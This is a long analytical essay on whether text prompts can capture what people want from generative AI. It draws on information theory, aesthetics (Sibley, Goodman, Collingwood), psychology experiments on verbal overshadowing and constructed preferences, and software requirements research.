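Designers who want more intricate outputs can write more code, which means working out what a good village or flower looks like and putting that knowledge into the program. For example, an update to *Minecraft* added villages to its worlds, but the game still used a 64-bit seed, so it could still generate at most 2⁶⁴ worlds. Rabii and Cook infer that the extra intricacy probably came from extra code. An easier approach is to combine parts at random in more ways. Adding ten bits of complexity this way multiplies the number of outputs by 1,024 but adds no knowledge to make them interestingly different, which leads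 to the sameness known as the oatmeal problem.

Kreminski applies the theorem to generative models by splitting the generator into a trained model and a prompt. Since the model is the same for everyone, only a longer prompt, a bigger model or further processing of the output can raise the maximum complexity. The larger an output is relative to its prompt, the more alike different people's outputs should be. This mathematical version of the "dearth of the author" would explain why several studies have found that people produce more similar work when they use AI tools, and why users of these tools often feel little ownership of the results.

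The theorem supports less than this, because its upper limit includes the size of the model. A ten-gigabyte model is 80 billion bits long, more than 3,000 times the raw size of the image, so the limit rules out nothing, and a one-word prompt could in principle yield a picture as intricate as any. A short prompt does limit how many different pictures people can get with a given seed, but with 5 × 10⁴⁹ possible prompts, that limit has little practical effect. The inequality doesn't imply that typical outputs look alike. How alike they look depends on how strongly a model favours its defaults, and the evidence for that comes from measuring outputs. Rabii and Cook note that Kolmogorov complexity wasn't designed with neural networks in mind, and they leave machine-learned generators to later work.

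Complexity is also a poor stand-in for meaning, because random noise has more of it than any painting. Emily Short, who writes interactive fiction, suggests a more useful standard in *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016). She thinks players soon look past generated variety unless it is connected to something they do. In her game *The Mary Jane of Tomorrow*, the player trains a robot. A book about cowgirls gives it a funny accent, and botany lessons make it very specific about the apples in an apple pie. The robot writes its own haiku, but they vary with what the player taught it. By this standard, how much of an output someone supplied matters less than whether their choices show in it.

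### A seed that somebody picked

A random seed can carry more information than a short prompt. A Midjourney seed carries up to 32 bits, while the ten characters of "cat pirate" carry between 6 and 13. In a footnote, however, Kreminski treats the seed's influence on the analysis as negligible because it adds a few bits and about the same amount each time.

The footnote is still right about a seed that the computer draws at random. Those 32 bits affect the picture, but no person chose them, so they add nothing to the person's share of it. A seed does reflect a person's judgment if they compared results before choosing it. Cross (2017), in *Practical procedural generation (for everyone!)*, reports that Compton went through as many generated planets for *Spore* as she could, listed the seeds of the good ones and threw out the rest, which was faster than writing a proper algorithm. The listed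 seeds look as arbitrary as any others and produce the same planets as before, but she kept them because she judged those planets to be good, so players saw the result of her taste.

Kreminski in effect concedes this elsewhere in the same paper. One illustration shows a finished picture among the many attempts that led to it, and Kreminski says the user added a lot of information through rerolls and adjustments. The final picture is no bigger than the first attempt, so onlookers can't see how much the user added. Kreminski thinks this is why people who have discarded dozens of images are puzzled to hear their work called soulless. The footnote therefore holds only for people who keep the first image they get.

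Someone who picks a seed by choosing one image out of four conveys at most two bits, although the seed itself is 32 bits long. Even Chiang accepts that a writer can use chance and still be the author. He told Erickson that the novelist Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by throwing coins and consulting the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination. Chiang doesn't object to this, because the coins prompted Dick to write and Dick still wrote the book.

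### Measuring the person's share of a text

Xie and colleagues have turned the idea of a person's share into a number. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start with the information in an output *y*, which is I(*y*) = −log p(*y*), where p(*y*) is the probability that the model would write *y* with no prompt at all. Given the person's input *x*, the information that remains is I(*y* | *x*) = −log p(*y* | *x*). The difference between them, I(*x*;*y*), is how much less surprising the input makes the output. Human contribution is this difference as a proportion of the total:

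φ = I(*x*;*y*) / I(*y*) = (I(*y*) − I(*y* | *x*)) / I(*y*)

If a model with no prompt had a 1 in 1,024 chance of writing "The cat buried the gold and forgot where," the sentence would contain 10 bits of information. In practice, a sentence of that length would be far less probable. The table shows the ratio for three invented inputs that all led to this sentence.

| Input | Chance of the sentence | Bits remaining | Ratio |
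|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a sentence." | 1 in 512 | 9 | 0.1 |
| "Write a sentence about a forgetful cat pirate." | 1 in 16 | 4 | 0.6 |
| The sentence itself, misspelt, with a request to correct it | 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.9 |

The ratio doesn't count lucky matches as the prompt's contribution. If "cat pirate" happens to produce a story about the grey, one-eyed cat that a parent had in mind, those details count as the model's because the prompt did little to make them likely.

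To test it, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 texts of each of four kinds: news articles, abstracts of academic papers, abstracts of patents, and poems. They reduced each text to a summary, a title and, except for the poems, a subject of two to four words. Six language models then either polished the full text or wrote a new one from one of the shorter inputs. The news articles averaged 533 words, their summaries 78, their titles 9 and their subjects 4. For every kind of text, the ratio was generally highest for polishing and fell as the input shrank. It also fell when a model wrote a longer text from the same title, and when the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. Telling the model to use rare words or to imitate human writing barely changed the ratio.

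Three paid annotators then compared pairs of cases and decided which showed more human contribution. The majority agreed with the measure on 95.93% of 1,500 pairs. The test was easy because Xie and colleagues included only pairs whose ratios differed by more than 0.1, and most disagreements came where the difference was under 0.2. The annotators could often have chosen correctly just by noticing that one person had supplied a whole article and the other only a title. The result supports the measure's ranking of cases, but it doesn't establish that a text with a ratio of 0.6 is 60% the person's work.

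In one real ChatGPT conversation, a user supplied a passage about a gifted young translator at a college for monsters and asked for it to be rewritten in the second person. The ratio was 0.929. In another, a user asked for a fifty-word description, in simple English, of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse, and the ratio was 0.161. Chiang's method of counting words would give the second user about 0.28, for fourteen words of prompt and fifty of text. Both 0.161 and 0.28 are low for someone who came up with the animal. The measure counts every bit alike, so the idea for the animal counts no more than an equally improbable turn of phrase.

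The high score of 0.929 is also flawed, because the measure counts everything in the input as the user's contribution. The user would have received the same score even if a friend or another model had written the passage.

Xie and colleagues also offer a version for texts whose origin is unknown. It estimates the least that a person must have contributed, by assuming that some plausible prompt led to the text and capping how surprising the text could be given that prompt. The estimate is 1 − *b*/*s*, where *s* is the text's average surprise per token when the model has no prompt and *b* is the cap. It agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs. For the Llama-3 model *b* is 0.55, so a page of words drawn at random from a dictionary, with a surprise of perhaps 10 per token, would score about 0.95 even though nobody chose the words. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the estimate can't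 be used to distinguish noise from originality.

The measure covers only text, and Xie and colleagues warn that it may not carry over directly to images. They also say that informational contribution is not the same as creativity, and that editing and selecting outputs can be significant creative work. The basic ratio doesn't count selection, so someone who rejects thirty-nine stories and keeps the fortieth gets the same score as someone who received that story on the first try.

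The ratio also doesn't measure whether the person cared about what the prompt fixed. Suppose two people send the same request for a sonnet about a lighthouse in November. One proposed marriage in a lighthouse in November, and the other copied the request from a list of sample prompts. If they receive the same sonnet, their ratios are identical. The first person may also have cared most about something the prompt left out, such as how the stairs smelled, which the ratio doesn't include.

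## What is hard to put into words at all

People leave many details out of a prompt because they would take too long to write down. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) work out an extreme case in *Position*. A colour image of 250 by 250 pixels is one of 2 to the power of 1,500,000 possible images. Singling it out with an alphabet of 32 characters, each worth five bits, takes at least 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel. They acknowledge that people want only a small part of these possible images.

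They also prove a more general result. Let H be the average information in a complete image, and σ the number of bits an acceptable output has to share with the image the person has in mind. Let Δ be the extra cost of using a general-purpose language for one particular kind of thing, and R the redundancy of a format made for it, such as an image file. A description in words then takes at least σ + Δ bits, while the file takes H + R, so words can be shorter only if

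σ < H + R − Δ.

Someone who would accept any picture of dogs on grass is far below this threshold, but if they want one particular frame of *101 Dalmatians*, it is better to send the frame than to describe it.

This theorem is about the length of a description, and a long one is still possible. Someone could dictate the small image pixel by pixel, and a listener could rebuild it exactly. But a person who only heard the 62,500 colours read out wouldn't know whether the face looked confident or shy. Suppose an illustrator likes a portrait they generated but wants the face to look "slightly less sure of itself". Adding more words to this five-word request may not make it any clearer.

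### A face slightly less sure of itself

The British philosopher Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that some words apply to a thing because of its plain features, yet no list of those features guarantees that they apply. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a painting uses pale colours or that a novel has many characters, but it takes some taste or sensitivity to tell that a vase is delicate, a line graceful or a colour scheme garish. A vase is delicate because of visible features such as its colour and curve, but no description of those features proves that it is delicate.

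Sibley contrasts "delicate" with "intelligent". Neither word has a fixed definition, but if we hear that someone masters facts, follows complicated instructions and solves chess problems, at some point we can no longer deny that they are intelligent. No list of plain features can establish in the same way that a thing is delicate, because a thing with every feature typical of delicacy may turn out to be anaemic or insipid. Plain features can only rule words out. For example, a painting that consists of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground can't be garish.

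Sibley argues that even if we had a name for every shade and curve, or a vast stock of samples to point to, we still couldn't state the conditions for delicacy, because a colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another. The effect depends on the whole combination, so a slight change anywhere may ruin it.

The illustrator has the same trouble. A prompt for lowered eyelids, raised inner eyebrows and a closed mouth may produce a face that looks sleepy or sly. Sibley allowed in a footnote that faces may sometimes be an exception. If a face has one red, rheumy eye, no other eye, a nose covered in warts and greenish skin, perhaps it must be ugly. It is hard to imagine a similar list for a face that looks "slightly less sure of itself".

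An image model may respond well to "graceful" in a prompt even though nobody can define the word. Sibley thought people learn such words from examples instead of rules, and image models also learn from examples, in the form of captioned pictures. But if his argument is right, no checklist of plain features can show that a picture is graceful, so someone who can recognize grace still has to look at it.

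The American philosopher Nelson Goodman drew a different contrast, between pictures and notations, in *Languages of Art* (1968). In a notation such as a musical score, each mark counts as one character, and a reader can tell which. A slightly crooked notehead on the line for G is still a G, so two copies of a score can differ in small ways and still specify the same notes. Goodman called pictures dense, which *Dance-Specific Aspects* explains as having characters that are hard or impossible to tell apart. He also called them replete, meaning that many of their aspects count. In his example, a line in an electrocardiogram might have the same shape as a line in a Hokusai drawing of Mount Fuji. Only the line's height at each point matters in the electrocardiogram, but in the drawing its thickness, its colour and the paper matter too.

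An eyelid can drop by any amount, but English words such as "slightly", "a little" and "barely" each cover a range of positions. Numbers can partly solve this problem, since the illustrator could ask for the lid to come down by two pixels. A digital image isn't dense in the strict sense, because each colour channel has only 256 levels and a computer can copy the file without error. Guczalski, in *The Density of Symbol Systems*, criticises the notion of density itself, which he thinks even Goodman's critics have treated as a neutral tool. In practice, though, pictures can differ in far more ways than people have names for, and because pictures are replete, the illustrator may not know that the eyelid is what to measure.

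Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a familiar face among a thousand others, but usually can't explain how. Polanyi accepted that people can communicate such knowledge with adequate means, as when a witness assembles a face for the police from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But the witness knew the face before seeing the pictures, and still can't explain how they matched the nose they remembered to the one in the picture.

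In the same way, the illustrator may reject twenty faces as too timid or too sad, then accept the next without knowing what changed. The missing instruction might be very short, such as "raise the left eyebrow a little", and still be harder to find than a long description like the list of pixels. Polanyi's point applies most directly to latent intent, since the person already has the preference and can act on it. Preferences that do not exist yet are a separate problem.

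### What describing does to memory and taste

In 1990, the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that describing a face made people worse at recognising it, an effect they called verbal overshadowing. Their participants watched a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. When everyone tried to pick him out of a line-up of photographs, those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to succeed.

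Their samples were small, and later studies tended to find a weaker effect. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore had many laboratories repeat the experiment with the original video and a plan agreed in advance. Participants watched the 44-second video, wrote for five minutes and spent 20 minutes on a crossword. They then saw eight faces and could choose one or say the robber was not among them. Because of an error in the plan, the description came before the crossword in the first round instead of after it, an order similar to that of another 1990 experiment. Most of the laboratories then ran a second round in the intended order. The table shows the percentage-point change in correct identifications among people who described the robber.

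| Order after the video | 1990 result | Replication | 95% interval | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, other task, line-up | −22 | −4.0 | −7.2 to −0.9 | 31 |
| Other task, description, line-up | −25 | −16.3 | −20.5 to −12.1 | 22 |

All 22 laboratories found an effect in the same direction when the description came just before the line-up. FORRT's *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2014 project as a successful replication.

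It is less clear that describing the robber damaged anyone's memory of him. Among people who answered wrongly, those who had written a description more often said the robber was absent and less often picked an innocent face. Writing may simply have made them more cautious. The robber was in every line-up, so caution could only lower their scores. Alogna and colleagues suggest adding line-ups without him to separate the two explanations.

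Someone who writes a prompt and immediately looks through four images is following the order that produced the larger effect. If the effect carries over to generated images, a parent who has just described the family's grey, one-eyed cat might be worse at spotting the best likeness, or quicker to reject all four. The experiment didn't test this, and the parent knows the cat much better than the participants knew a stranger they had seen in a 44-second video.

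Putting a preference into words can also change it. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. After rating the posters, each student got an unexpected offer to take one home and chose it while the experimenter was out of the room.

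Twenty of the 21 students who hadn't given reasons (95%) chose a poster of a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). An average of 25 days later, a caller reached 40 of the students and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, with a standard score of −0.26 against +0.26 for the others, where zero is the overall average. When they made their choice, the two groups had liked their posters equally.

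Wilson and colleagues think the students came up with reasons that were easy to put into words. Those who gave reasons listed about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although students who gave no reasons rated those posters low. The ratings of those who gave reasons closely followed what they had written. Later, when they had forgotten their reasons, their usual taste probably returned, and the poster on their wall no longer matched it.

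This is one small study of women at one university, and it is unclear whether it has been replicated. The effect looked strongest among students with little art training, but the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports a similar result from a related experiment, in which 49 students tasted strawberry jams and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings. However, disagreeing with an expert about jam does no harm, and the poster study avoided this weakness by asking people how satisfied they were.

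Explaining a feeling also differs from describing it. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that people can attend to a feeling without changing it, as long as they don't try to explain it. Their result is most relevant to someone who tells a model why one draft is better than another and then asks for more of whatever they mentioned. An illustrator who prefers a portrait for its hesitant look, but finds the warm light easier to praise, may get a new draft with warmer light rather than a more hesitant look.

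### Text as the main control

Some artists and researchers conclude that text is the wrong main control for visual art. Ahmed Elgammal, a computer scientist and artist, argued in The Conversation in 2023 that newer image generators would give people more control but would not remove this "foundational" limit. He wrote that visual artists usually work from memories, photographs and other art, so a system driven by language puts an extra barrier between them and the canvas, and they end up searching for keywords that happen to produce what they want.

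Playform AI, a generative art platform that Elgammal founded, surveyed more than 500 artists and designers. They rated their control over the results between 4 and 5 out of 10. Only 46% found the tools very useful, and another 32% found them somewhat useful but couldn't fit them into their work. The respondents were rating the tools of 2023, and their low scores for control could mean either that they couldn't put what they wanted into words or that the models didn't follow their words. Elgammal also has a commercial interest in the question.

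An abstract painter interviewed for *Large-scale Text-to-Image Generation Models for Visual Artists' Creative Works* (2022) worried that "the delicate feeling will volatilize while translating it." He develops a painting through constant interaction with the canvas, so part of his difficulty may be that he has no finished picture in mind to describe.

In *Is Writing Prompts Really Making Art?*, Jon McCormack of Monash University, Cruz Gambardella and colleagues (2023) question the promise that anyone who can type can make art. They point to the limits of what language can describe, the training data, and the absence of physical materials and a body. In a follow-up, *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024) examined more than three million prompts for Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. In the most recent set, from late 2023, about a third of the common phrases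 concerned resolution, realism, mood, detail or lighting. They conclude that prompting makes people fixate on surface appearance, possibly at the expense of narrative and individuality.

The prompts are an unreliable guide to what people had in mind, though. "Trending on artstation", a reference to a website where commercial artists show their work, was among the most common phrases in 2022. Early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended it, and users needed such phrases at the time to get good pictures. It had dropped out of the top ten by late 2023, when newer versions no longer required it. People had been using the phrase because it worked, and as McCormack and colleagues note, they judge whether a prompt worked by looking at the picture.

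Artists made visual art from instructions long before image generators existed. The American artist Sol LeWitt began making wall drawings in 1968, and many of them consist of written instructions for other people to carry out. One calls for lines in four colours, neither short nor straight, that cross and touch at random and cover the entire wall. LeWitt expected different people to carry out the same plan differently, and he regarded their decisions as part of it. He left the exact position of each line open because he was willing to accept any of the results.

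In 1923 László Moholy-Nagy, who taught at the Bauhaus art school in Germany, had a sign factory make a set of abstract pictures in enamel. He later recalled ordering them by telephone, with the factory's colour chart and a sheet of graph paper in front of him, while the supervisor at the other end marked the shapes on matching paper. Lucia Moholy, his wife at the time, remembered him placing the order in person. Even if she was right, the method he described would have worked, because the numbered colours and squares form something close to a notation in Goodman's sense, and neither person would have had to interpret a word like "delicate".

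These works show that verbal instructions can produce visual art. They are weaker evidence that instructions can produce any picture an artist might want, because LeWitt and Moholy-Nagy chose pictures that suited their instructions. Drawing a face with a hesitant expression on Moholy-Nagy's graph paper, for example, would require very small squares.

Another reply is that some people's art is already made of words. IE University's *From Prompt to Image*, by a writer who moved into visual art, treats prompting as an extension of writing, which has always relied on readers to supply the images. *The Prompt Artists* (2023) describes prolific users who consider the prompt and the image together to be the artwork. Some of them read architectural blogs to find phrases that will make their images distinctive, so people can sometimes fix a lack of vocabulary by reading.

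Novelists can type the exact sentence they want, but they still face Sibley's problem when they describe an effect and leave the sentences to a model. If a novelist asks for a narrator who is slightly less sure of herself, the model may add "perhaps" and "I think" until she sounds evasive. Wagner and colleagues suggest that having a model turn brief notes into prose is efficient when the writer doesn't mind what style results, but that a prompt alone becomes less adequate as the requirements get stricter. They recommend combining the prompt with partial drafts or later editing.

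### Sketches, samples and pointing

For images, too, Wagner and colleagues recommend combining words for the general idea with sketches or masks for layout and particular details. A sketch shows position, proportion and outline, which is why the *Text + Sketch* compression method sent one with the text. The illustrator could set the tilt of the head with two or three strokes, but would need a paragraph to describe it.

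A mask is an area that a person marks on an image to show where to make a change. Words work well enough for parts that have names, such as the left eyebrow, but badly for the patch of shadow beside the mouth that makes the whole face look smug. An illustrator can mark that patch and ask for a change there while leaving the rest of the portrait alone. A slider controls the size of a change, which helps when "slightly" is too coarse, but someone must first find a direction in the model that matches the quality being changed, such as one that runs from confident to hesitant.

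A reference image conveys an exact shade, a texture or a likeness, including details the person using it has never noticed. Elgammal wrote that before text prompts became common, artists usually trained models on their own images, which let them pass on a whole style. Recordings can do something similar for sound. In *Robot Synesthesia* (2023), a system made one set of paintings from several clips of women singing and another from text descriptions of the same clips. Both sets tended to suit the sounds, but they looked very different. The researchers took this as a hint that language can't fully describe a sound. But they compared the paintings by eye, and the difference doesn't show that the ones made from sound were more faithful to it.

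A sample also doesn't show which of its features matter, but words can specify them. Goodman pointed out that a tailor's swatch is a sample of a cloth's colour and weave but not of its size or shape, and people know this only because they know how tailors use swatches. If the illustrator uploads a photograph of an aunt, the photograph alone doesn't specify whether the model should copy her expression, her hair or the lighting in her kitchen. The illustrator can specify this by adding "only the expression" to the prompt.

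Even then, the result may disappoint, because Sibley's argument applies to samples as well as names. The portrait can reproduce the exact curve of the aunt's hesitant smile from the photograph, but with different eyebrows, the smile may look like a smirk.

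## Whether people know what they want before they see it

An illustrator who rejects twenty portraits and accepts the next may lack words for what they want, but they do want something. Other people start without any such preference, and better words wouldn't help them. The argument about these people has three steps:

1. People often start a creative task before they have formed an aim.
2. Nobody can describe an aim that does not exist yet.
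3. So in those cases no prompt can contain the aim, however long it is.

Sibley and Polanyi were concerned with what people can't put into words. The argument that people may not know what they want before they see it would hold even if people could put everything into words. If English had a word for every position of an eyelid and every shade of doubt, the illustrator could use those words to order the right face. But the user who found an essay too formal, and had no answer when the assistant asked which tone would be better, still wouldn't know which tone to ask for.

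Step 2 is almost true by definition, but it has a gap, because people can refer to a thing without describing it. "The picture I would like best" refers to one picture, as long as there is a fact about which picture that is. A good friend can sometimes choose a present that someone had never thought of wanting, and a model with enough information about that person might do the same.

The conclusion also covers only what a prompt contains, not how good the output is. A parent with no picture in mind can still type "cat pirate" and be delighted. Once that first image has given them an idea of what they want, they can write a second prompt.

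Most of the disagreement is about step 1. Kreminski and Chung (2024), in *Intent Elicitation in Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity*, distinguish two reasons a creative tool may fail to give people what they want. Underexpression means the user has an intent but hasn't fully stated it. Uncertainty means the user doesn't know some part of their own intent, so they can't state it. These correspond roughly to latent and unformed intent, although people can also be uncertain about a preference they already have.

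They also describe fixation, in which a user puts all their effort into one narrow way of reaching a broader goal. Someone who keeps asking for a bigger pirate hat may really want the cat to look menacing. Their prompts accurately describe an aim, but not the one that matters most to them.

### Art without a plan

The best-known philosophical source for step 1 is *The Principles of Art* (1938), in which the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood tries to separate art from craft. *The Meaning of Craft*, an extract from the book, lists six marks of a craft. One is that the maker knows precisely what the result will be before making it. By this standard, someone who sets out to make a table somewhere between two feet by four and three feet by six is not a craftsman.

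He argued that art doesn't require this knowledge. A poet out walking finds a line in his head, then another, and alters them until he likes them. A sculptor playing with clay finds it turning into a little dancing man. Neither is carrying out a plan, but we still call the results art.

Collingwood thought that artists start with an emotion they don't yet understand and become conscious of it by expressing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* quotes a passage in which all they can say at first is "I feel … I don't know what I feel." In his view, a poet who had something like a blueprint for the poem would already have composed it. But *Artistic Expression as Interpretation* quotes another passage, which describes expression as "a directed process" even though nobody has foreseen its end.

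Collingwood also rejected the suggestion that psychologists could help poets by naming finer distinctions between emotions. He thought this would do harm, because describing a feeling puts it in a class with others. The word "anger" fits thousands of occasions, but the poet is trying to understand one particular anger, at a certain person for a certain cause. Part of his objection is that general words miss the particular case, which a perfect language would fix. But he also held that the poet doesn't know which anger it is until the poem takes shape, and no language would change that.

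His examples establish less than step 1 requires. He was attacking the theory that all art is craft, and a few exceptions were enough to refute it. He conceded that works made entirely without a plan may all be trifling, and that the greatest works of art may always involve some planning. He thought some trace of unplanned making survives in even the most elaborate works, but he didn't estimate how much.

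Elsewhere Collingwood went too far in the other direction, claiming that someone making art in the proper sense can't begin by deciding that it will be a comedy. Plenty of people have set out to write a comedy and written a good one. Collingwood could reply that they were producing amusement, which is where he placed most of Shakespeare, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But then his claim would apply to little of what playwrights do.

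The plausibility of step 1 also depends on what counts as an aim. Kreminski's "intent" includes the endocept, the psychiatrist Silvano Arieti's term for a vague early impulse that a person can't yet put into words. By that standard, the poet has an intent from the moment he feels the disturbance. Step 1 is more plausible if an aim must be definite enough to favour some finished works over others.

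### Steering without a target

In *Creativity in Art* (1958), the American philosopher Vincent Tomas contrasted the artist with a rifleman, who knows what he wants to hit and how to hit it. He said the artist doesn't know at first what the target is but can tell that certain directions are wrong, which he called "critical control". Glickman (1976) sets out this comparison in *Creativity in the Arts* before criticising it. Like Tomas, the Japanese philosopher Murayama (村山) notes in *意図を明確化するとはどういうことか* that artists clarify their intentions as they work, unlike people shooting at a target or stopping a cab.

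As Gaut and Livingston (2003) summarise his argument in *The Creation of Art*, Tomas thought the target must be unknown because an artist who could envisage the final work at the start would already have finished creating it. Others have used the same reasoning to argue that creative work can't be predicted, since anyone who could predict a particular line of a poem would be its creator instead of the poet.

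Glickman accepts this as a conceptual truth, but it does little to support step 1, which requires people's aims to be unformed when they write their prompts. Tomas allowed that a sculptor may know exactly how a sculpture will look before touching the stone. In that case, he said, the creative act was over when the sculptor had the idea, and only the execution remains. Someone who works out a picture before typing a prompt is in the same position. Their aim must have been unformed at some point, as everyone's must, but it was formed before they wrote the prompt.

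Glickman also has doubts about critical control. Some works seem to have come in a single outpouring, and Tomas counted them as creative because their makers at least read them over afterwards and approved. Glickman finds it paradoxical that this should matter, since the work would be the same if nobody had read it over. He adds that two artists can both steer away from whatever feels wrong, yet only one of them may produce anything new and valuable. An artist's sense that a work is going right is therefore weak evidence that it is heading toward a particular result.

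In *On the Creation of Art* (1965), the American philosopher Monroe Beardsley asked what guides an artist in making a work. He described two usual answers. One is that the artist works toward a goal. The other, which he attributed to Collingwood, is that an initial emotion drives the work. Beardsley objected to the second that artists who don't know what they feel until they have expressed it can't check that the finished expression matches the original feeling. His own answer was that the unfinished work guides the artist, who responds after each stroke to the possibilities and faults now visible on the canvas.

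In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, describes an architecture student called Petra whose design for an elementary school won't fit the slope of the site. Her teacher, Quist, draws over her plans and sets the classrooms at different levels down the slope. He then notices that the steps between them, about five feet high, would make nooks on a child's scale, which nobody had asked for. Schön calls this a "conversation" with the materials of the situation, meaning that designers draw something, see consequences they hadn't intended, and revise the problem as well as the solution.

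It is a single tutorial, but it shows that an aim can be partly formed. Petra and Quist knew from the start that they were designing a school for children of certain ages on a certain hillside, but they didn't know the shape of the building. Allen, in *The Programming Theory of Creativity*, calls such broad aims planning intentions. They make some of the more specific implementation intentions more likely without settling them. Petra could have written a useful prompt from her planning intentions, but it could not have included the nooks.

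### Clients who know it when they see it

Software developers met the same problem, even though their field has unusually exact languages. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, wrote in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that the hardest part of building software is deciding precisely what to build. He argued that clients don't know what they want and usually don't know which questions they need to answer. He thought they couldn't specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

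Engineers have formal notations in which a requirement has exactly one meaning. Writing requirements in such a notation may reveal that a client has never considered what should happen when two people book the same seat, but the client still has to decide.

Barry Boehm, another software engineer, wrote in 1988 about users who can't say what they want but will know it when they see it. In *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984), Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt had seven teams write versions of the same small program, four starting from a written specification and three from a prototype. The prototyping teams produced programs that performed about as well, with about 40% less code and 45% less effort. Their programs were easier to learn and use, but somewhat weaker in functionality and robustness.

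One would expect people to judge ease of use badly from a document and well from a working program, so the result fits Brooks's view. But it comes from only seven teams, and the written specifications led to more coherent designs. The experiment compared ways of building and did not examine what clients had known at the start.

Kreminski and Chung report something closer to a direct observation, from developing Patchwork, a shared canvas on which groups invent a fictional world with help from a language model and an image generator. Early versions gave users as much direct control as possible. As testing widened, Kreminski and Chung saw that users "rarely arrived" with a sophisticated idea of the world they wanted and discovered their intent as they went. The testing was informal, partly with the development team itself, and they report no counts. A playful group tool for inventing worlds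 probably also attracts people who haven't planned one.

Kreminski and Chung suggest that creative users may *necessarily* be unaware of part of their intent, because creative solutions are surprising. That doesn't quite follow, since a solution can surprise other people even when the user had already thought of it.

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to measure how long artists leave their aims open. In a study described in *The Creative Vision* (1976), they gave 31 male art students a table with 27 objects on it. Each student chose some objects, arranged them on a second table and drew them. Some students picked a few objects, set them out and began drawing. Others handled many objects, examined them closely, chose unusual ones, and kept changing the composition well into the drawing. Experts who hadn't seen the students at work tended to find the second group's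 drawings more original. About seven years later, the students who had explored more also tended to be more successful as artists.

People given the same open task differed in how soon they settled on an aim. The study can't show how often artists start without one when left to themselves, because the task pushed everyone towards doing so: nobody could have planned a drawing of objects they hadn't seen. The link with originality gives some reason not to treat a late decision as a failure to prepare, although more able students may have been more inclined to explore.

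### Meno's question

If people don't know what they want, it is odd that they know it when they see it. Plato raised a general version of this puzzle in the *Meno*. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for a thing without knowing what it is. Even someone who came across it, he says, couldn't know it was the thing they hadn't known. Socrates turns this into a dilemma. People can't inquire into what they know, since they have no need to, or into what they don't know, since they don't know what to look for. In *The Possibility of Inquiry*, Gail Fine calls the two passages together "Meno's paradox".

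The paradox applies to a parent scrolling through generated pictures of cat pirates. If the parent already knows which picture they want, they are only looking for it, but if they don't, it is unclear how they recognize the ninth as the right one.

Plato's most famous answer is that the soul learned things before birth and recollects them. Applied here, it means that the parent had the preference all along and the ninth picture merely reminded them of it. This explains why they stopped, but it also means their intent was latent, which would make step 1 false of this parent.

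The *Meno* also contains a more modest answer, that a searcher can rely on true beliefs that fall short of knowledge. The parent may be sure that the picture is for a six-year-old, has to be funny and mustn't frighten her. These conditions rule out most cat pictures, but several hundred may still meet them, and the conditions give no reason to choose the ninth over the tenth.

Polanyi used the paradox to argue for tacit knowledge. He thought people can search for something they can't describe because they already know more about it than they can tell. This explains well how a witness looks for a face, but it is awkward as a defence of step 1. If the parent's tacit standard already favoured the ninth picture, the parent had an aim that a perfect language could have expressed. To the extent that Polanyi's answer explains recognition, then, it implies that the intent was underexpressed rather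 than uncertain.

The remaining possibility is that the parent didn't recognise anything. They looked at the picture and liked the tilt of the head, and when they said "That's the one", they were making a decision that felt like a discovery. This removes the paradox and preserves step 1, but it means the common phrase "I know it when I see it" doesn't describe what the parent did.

If people have a standing preference, they should choose much the same picture on different days, whatever the order of the pictures or the wording of the question. If they decide on the spot, their choice should vary more with the day, the order and the wording.

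### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists have found many preferences of the second kind, most famously in gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bets and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. One bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

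Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put the higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one, even though someone who prefers the safe bet ought to ask more for it. They seem to have focused on the chance of winning when choosing and on the dollar amounts when pricing. Economists who suspected a flaw in the method repeated the experiment with real money, and the reversals remained.

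Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out a preference when asked, rather than consulting a list they already have, and that the method they use depends on the question. The students who changed their choice of poster after writing down their reasons also fit this account.

The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival explanation in the 1990s, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are, so the reversals happen early on, while people are still confused. A collector who has handled a thousand posters, for example, may be hard to sway.

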